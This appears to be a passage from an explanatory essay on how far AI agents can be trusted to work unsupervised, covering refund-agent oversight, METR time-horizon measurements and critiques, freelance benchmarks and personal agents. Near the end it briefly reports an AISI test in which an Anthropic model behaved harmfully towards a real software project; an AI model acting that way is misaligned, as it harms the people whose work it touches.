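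Reviewers who approve everything are harder to detect, because an excellent agent also produces a long run of approvals. To check, the owner could disconnect the payment tool and slip ten wrong refunds into the queue. If her employee catches all ten, she can be 95% confident that he catches at least 74% of errors like those.

A second reviewer helps if the two miss different errors. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people checking a web agent's answers caught 13 of 24 errors. Two such reviewers would catch about 79% if their mistakes were independent, but fewer if both found the same errors hard to see or each relied on the other to be careful. Utah's requirement for two independent physicians could fail for the same reasons.

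Permissions can also remain in place after they are needed. Suppose the owner raises the refund cap to $250 for the holiday rush and forgets to lower it. In March the agent still has the higher limit, and it may be running on a new model that she has never tested with that limit. An expiry date makes forgetting less risky, because the permission lapses unless somebody renews it. Utah's agreements initially last up to 12 months, and the state may grant up to two extensions of 12 months each.

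Renewal can become a formality too. The owner should look at how often the agent used a permission and what went wrong before she extends it. If the agent issued only two refunds above $100 over the whole holiday season, she could easily have approved them herself.

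## Testing the predicted limits against what agents do

The shop owner sets her caps partly by guesswork because she doesn't know how often an unsupervised agent would make mistakes. Economists and engineers predict that agents will fail more often as jobs get longer and will do badly where nobody can check results quickly. They also expect people to watch agents closely where mistakes have serious consequences. By late 2026 there was enough evidence to test much of this, though much of that evidence came from companies that sell agents.

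### Measuring the length of job an agent can do

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tests how long a job AI systems can do on their own. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the testers arrive at it:

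1. Skilled professionals do each task as fast as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. The agent makes six separate attempts at the task without help, and software scores each one.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time.
4. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

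ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose β is 0.69, which means that each doubling in length halves the odds of success. An agent with a five-hour horizon would then complete 33% of ten-hour tasks and 80% of 75-minute tasks. To get 99% reliability, its user would have to stick to tasks of about three minutes. METR reports horizons at 50% and 80% but not at 99%, because that would take many more tasks, all of them very short. Unfortunately, someone who plans to leave an agent unsupervised would often want the 99% figure.

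Time horizons measure task length by how long people take, not by how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to the material, so an experienced employee might do a "five-hour" task much faster. The tasks are also fairly narrow, since most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they come with clear instructions and an automatic score.

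An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds in about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies widely from task to task. On METR's earlier set of tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts at a task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time. Many of the failed tasks therefore seem to have been beyond GPT-5, and running it again would have helped with only about a third of the tasks.

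### How fast the horizons have grown

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these estimates for models released between 2023 and 2025.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
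| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

GPT-5's time horizon is 55% longer on this set of tasks than on the earlier one. Such differences come mostly from METR's changes to the tasks and from random variation between runs.

Between 2019 and 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months. Growth sped up towards the end of that period, with horizons doubling every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for models since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year. At that rate, a five-hour horizon in late 2025 would have grown to about 50 hours by late 2026, or more than a week of full-time work.

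The growth has surprised even people who study it. When Claude Opus 4.5 held the record for the longest horizon, at about five hours, a METR researcher guessed that the record would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. About a month later, the same researcher wrote a post called *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were estimated to take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. The November update added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones.

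### How much of the trend to believe

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time t a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂ t with a flexible function, f(log₂ t), that is the same for all 26 systems and can rise at different speeds but never falls. The flexible function was better than the straight line at predicting results they had held back from the analysis.

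The function was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but the leading agents passed the flat stretch some time ago, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. The finding is a bigger problem for extrapolating to tasks that take weeks, because there could be another flat or steep stretch at lengths where METR has had few tasks.

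The human times are also uncertain. METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks, so it used an expert's estimate for those. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a five-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 2 to 11.5 hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

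ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time might be different.

Models may also have seen some of the answers during training. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* estimates that almost two thirds of the tasks METR took from one collection, HCAST, carry some risk of this, and that about a third have solutions in models' training data. That would make the measured horizons too long, although memorised answers can't explain success on problems nobody had solved before.

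On clean software tasks, agents' ability is mostly what limits task length, and that limit has risen quickly. Agents still fail more often on longer tasks, as the formula for multiplying success rates predicts. But a company that set a maximum task length in 2025 based on what agents could do then should retest that limit.

### Similar work inside a company

Agents do less well on a company's own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

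OpenAI followed this in November with a second report under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), about where its agents still perform unevenly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives some of the figures. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

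*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about their own use of agents. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for matching models. Naam's other ratios imply that the internal horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

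OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks lasting two to four hours probably implies a 50% horizon of about two hours. The 80% horizon of 12 minutes is about a tenth of that, compared with a quarter in the example with β at 0.69. If OpenAI's two figures cover similar mixes of work, success there falls rather slowly as tasks get longer, and many short tasks fail for reasons other than length. The difference between checking a training run and writing inference code suggests that the kind of work matters a great deal.

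Naam concludes that the well-known charts are badly misleading about what AI can do. He acknowledges that impossible requests may account for part of the gap between those charts and results from ordinary work. Suppose 15% of the tasks people give an agent are impossible for anyone, perhaps because a file is missing. The agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon could stay very short even as it got much better at everything else. Still, owners who leave an agent alone will sometimes give it impossible jobs too, so results from ordinary work are a better guide for them than results from tasks that testers have cleaned up.

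Money can also be a limit. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's researchers run up agent costs of up to $23,000 a day. Someone paid $500,000 a year costs about $2,000 per working day, so that spending is worthwhile only if the agents add at least as much value as 11 or 12 such people would.

### Work that software can't score

METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to score, and the staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

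The result on philosophical arguments is easier to interpret because it includes a human comparison. The result on designs has none, and METR's researchers might also reject most of what a new colleague designed. A score of zero can also come from bad luck in a small sample. A model with a 26% chance of producing a useful design on each attempt would produce none in ten attempts about 5% of the time.

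Models are likely to be weaker at such work because it is harder to train them for it. Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This is easy when software can tell whether an attempt succeeded, but hard when success is ill-defined or takes a year to confirm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on work that is harder to verify.

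Automatic scores can also hide failures in programming. *METR research update* describes how agents from early 2025 handled 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Their code often worked but wasn't usable as written because of missing tests, bad formatting or poor general quality. The agents are old and the sample is small, but automatic scoring could have the same weakness in tests of newer agents.

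Tax advice has a similar problem, since a correct answer can leave out what the client most needs to know. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests agents on 50 simulated tax jobs, with 1,789 files that include conflicting records and problems the client hasn't mentioned. In one example, a woman called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An agent correctly told her that either date would satisfy the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't warn her that she would stop meeting the rule around the end of August 2027, which could be expensive if the sale ran late. Anna would have found nothing wrong if she had only checked the answer to her question. (Surge AI sells training data and expert labour to AI developers, so it benefits if people think agents need more of both.)

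Better training might fix some of this. If developers pay enough tax advisers to mark agents' work, agents should miss fewer deadlines. The evidence so far doesn't show whether models can't learn the judgment they lack or whether it is just expensive to teach.

### A proof found in 88 hours

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, is an extreme case of work that is hard to do but easy to check. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

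If every agent ran the whole time, together they did 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years. Mathematicians had been stuck on the problem for decades. The prediction that agents falter on difficult, unfamiliar work would have been a poor guide here, but the prediction about checking fits this case much better because software did the checking.

Agents that are nearly always wrong can be very useful for finding proofs, which software can check, but almost useless for designing tests that a researcher has to judge. As a simplified example, suppose 10,000 agents work separately and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a proof. There is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed, and the software will pick out the correct proof. If the same agents each design a test of AI systems for METR, and a researcher needs half an hour to judge each design, finding the good one could take 5,000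 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

People still chose the problem, and they may also have supplied the method. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the proof is weaker evidence that AI can choose a promising approach, but it still shows that agents could carry out the work once they had one.

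### Paid projects

The work in the Remote Labor Index is closer to what a small business might buy. The index gives AI agents real freelance projects that people had been paid to do, and measures how often the agent's result is judged at least as good as a professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced it, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

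That increase could change whether an agent is worth trying. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project. An agent's attempt costs $20, and the buyer needs an hour, worth $75, to judge the result. If it isn't good enough, she hires the freelancer.

| Agent's success rate | Expected cost of trying the agent first |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | $680 |
| 21% | $569 |
| 41.3% | $447 |

Trying the agent first saves money once it succeeds more than about 16% of the time. All three November scores are above that, and the best score from a year earlier was far below it.

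The agent still isn't safe to leave alone. If the buyer sent its work to a client unchecked, the work would fall short of the professional standard 59% of the time. At least on these projects, the agent's ability still limits unsupervised work, although cost need no longer rule out supervised work. The index counts a slightly worse logo and a useless one as the same failure, so a buyer who would accept work below the professional standard might do better than the table implies.

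### How much freedom people give agents

Even if an agent can do a job alone, its user may not let it. Anthropic calls this a "deployment overhang" in its February 2026 study. Anthropic contrasts Claude Code's running times (a median of 45 seconds, and over 45 minutes for the longest 0.1%) with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

The gap is smaller than it looks, because METR's five hours is the time a person would need. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, it finishes a five-hour task in an hour, which isn't much longer than Claude Code's longest stretches. Anthropic cautions that the two measures aren't directly comparable. The longest stretches became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing quickly and people were returning from holiday to more tightly defined work.

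Figures from Anthropic's own staff are more informative. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, and the number of times people intervened fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Users gave the agent more freedom as it improved, so it is hard to say how much of the drop in interventions came from ability and how much from trust.

Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers' software gives a broader picture:

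| Type of tool call | Share |
|---|---|
| From agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
| With some apparent human involvement | 73% |
| For software engineering | Nearly 50% |
| Apparently irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |

These figures are consistent with people using agents mainly where they can undo mistakes, although 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions. Claude classified the actions with access to only part of each customer's system. A person might have reviewed some of the apparently unsupervised work later, and some of the riskier actions were probably tests.

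People had some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them, and complex tasks may come from experienced users who trust the agent more. Complex tasks aren't necessarily risky, though, since even a very complicated compiler may do no harm until somebody uses it.

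When Claude Code stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It stopped to ask about a vague or incomplete request in 13% of cases, because it lacked passwords or access in 12%, and to request approval in 11%. Missing access or approval therefore explains only about a quarter of the stops. When users interrupted Claude, the most common reason was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%).

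The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* overstates how concentrated agent use is in programming. About half of the tool calls came from other fields, although none of those fields accounted for more than a few percent. Programmers may be ahead because software is easy to test and restore, as the theory about the effort of checking predicts, or because they built the first agents and built them for themselves. If the second explanation is right, other professions should catch up as products improve, even where checking still takes a lot of effort.

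More recent figures show heavier use but don't settle this. According to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That includes time spent giving instructions and reading results, so it doesn't measure unsupervised work.

Company surveys are even weaker evidence. A survey that counts organisations deploying agents, such as KPMG's, could treat a firm with one agent that drafts replies for staff to approve the same as a firm with a thousand agents running overnight. Managers may also call an ordinary chatbot an agent, or have little idea what their employees let agents do. Researchers would learn more by asking firms which actions an agent took last week without anybody's approval.

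### Agents in people's own accounts

In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* said that agents couldn't reliably handle even relatively low-skill computer work like remote executive assistance. Less than two years later, companies are selling agents to the general public for much the same work.

OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 and on December 2 opened them to $20-a-month subscribers. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026), Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things on their own initiative, through any accounts the user connects. In CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026), Mark Zuckerberg says that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Muse, Meta's competing agent, in a month and a half.

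These settings are fairly open. A personal agent may have to deal with a landlord, a cancelled flight and a fraudulent email in one morning, and its user probably hasn't written down what she wants in each case. So agents have been given much more permission in the kind of setting where many people expected it to stay limited.

It is much harder to say whether ability has moved as far. Ten million accounts suggest that people are willing to try Muse, but some users may never have connected a bank card, and others may read every email before it goes out. A high number of purchases wouldn't prove much either, because it would include mistaken ones. Meta and OpenAI could publish how often users return what their agents buy, or how often they have to apologise for an email their agent sent. Without figures like these, personal agents could be spreading because they work well or because people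 deploy agents they can't realistically check.

Driverless taxis provide better evidence about machines working among strangers, because operators must report collisions and a crash is hard to overlook. A personal agent's mistakes can be much less visible. If it accepts too low a price for a sofa, the seller may never find out that another buyer would have paid $100 more.

Factors other than skill also matter in an open setting. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a test in which a capable Anthropic model behaved harmfully towards a real software project.

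Users can limit the damage an agent can do by connecting it to fewer accounts, much as Utah restricts its prescribing AI to a short list of treatments. An agent that reads a calendar and suggests meeting times doesn't need access to a credit card. But restricting access also limits what users can learn about an agent's ability, because if they never let it buy anything, they will have no record of how well it shops.
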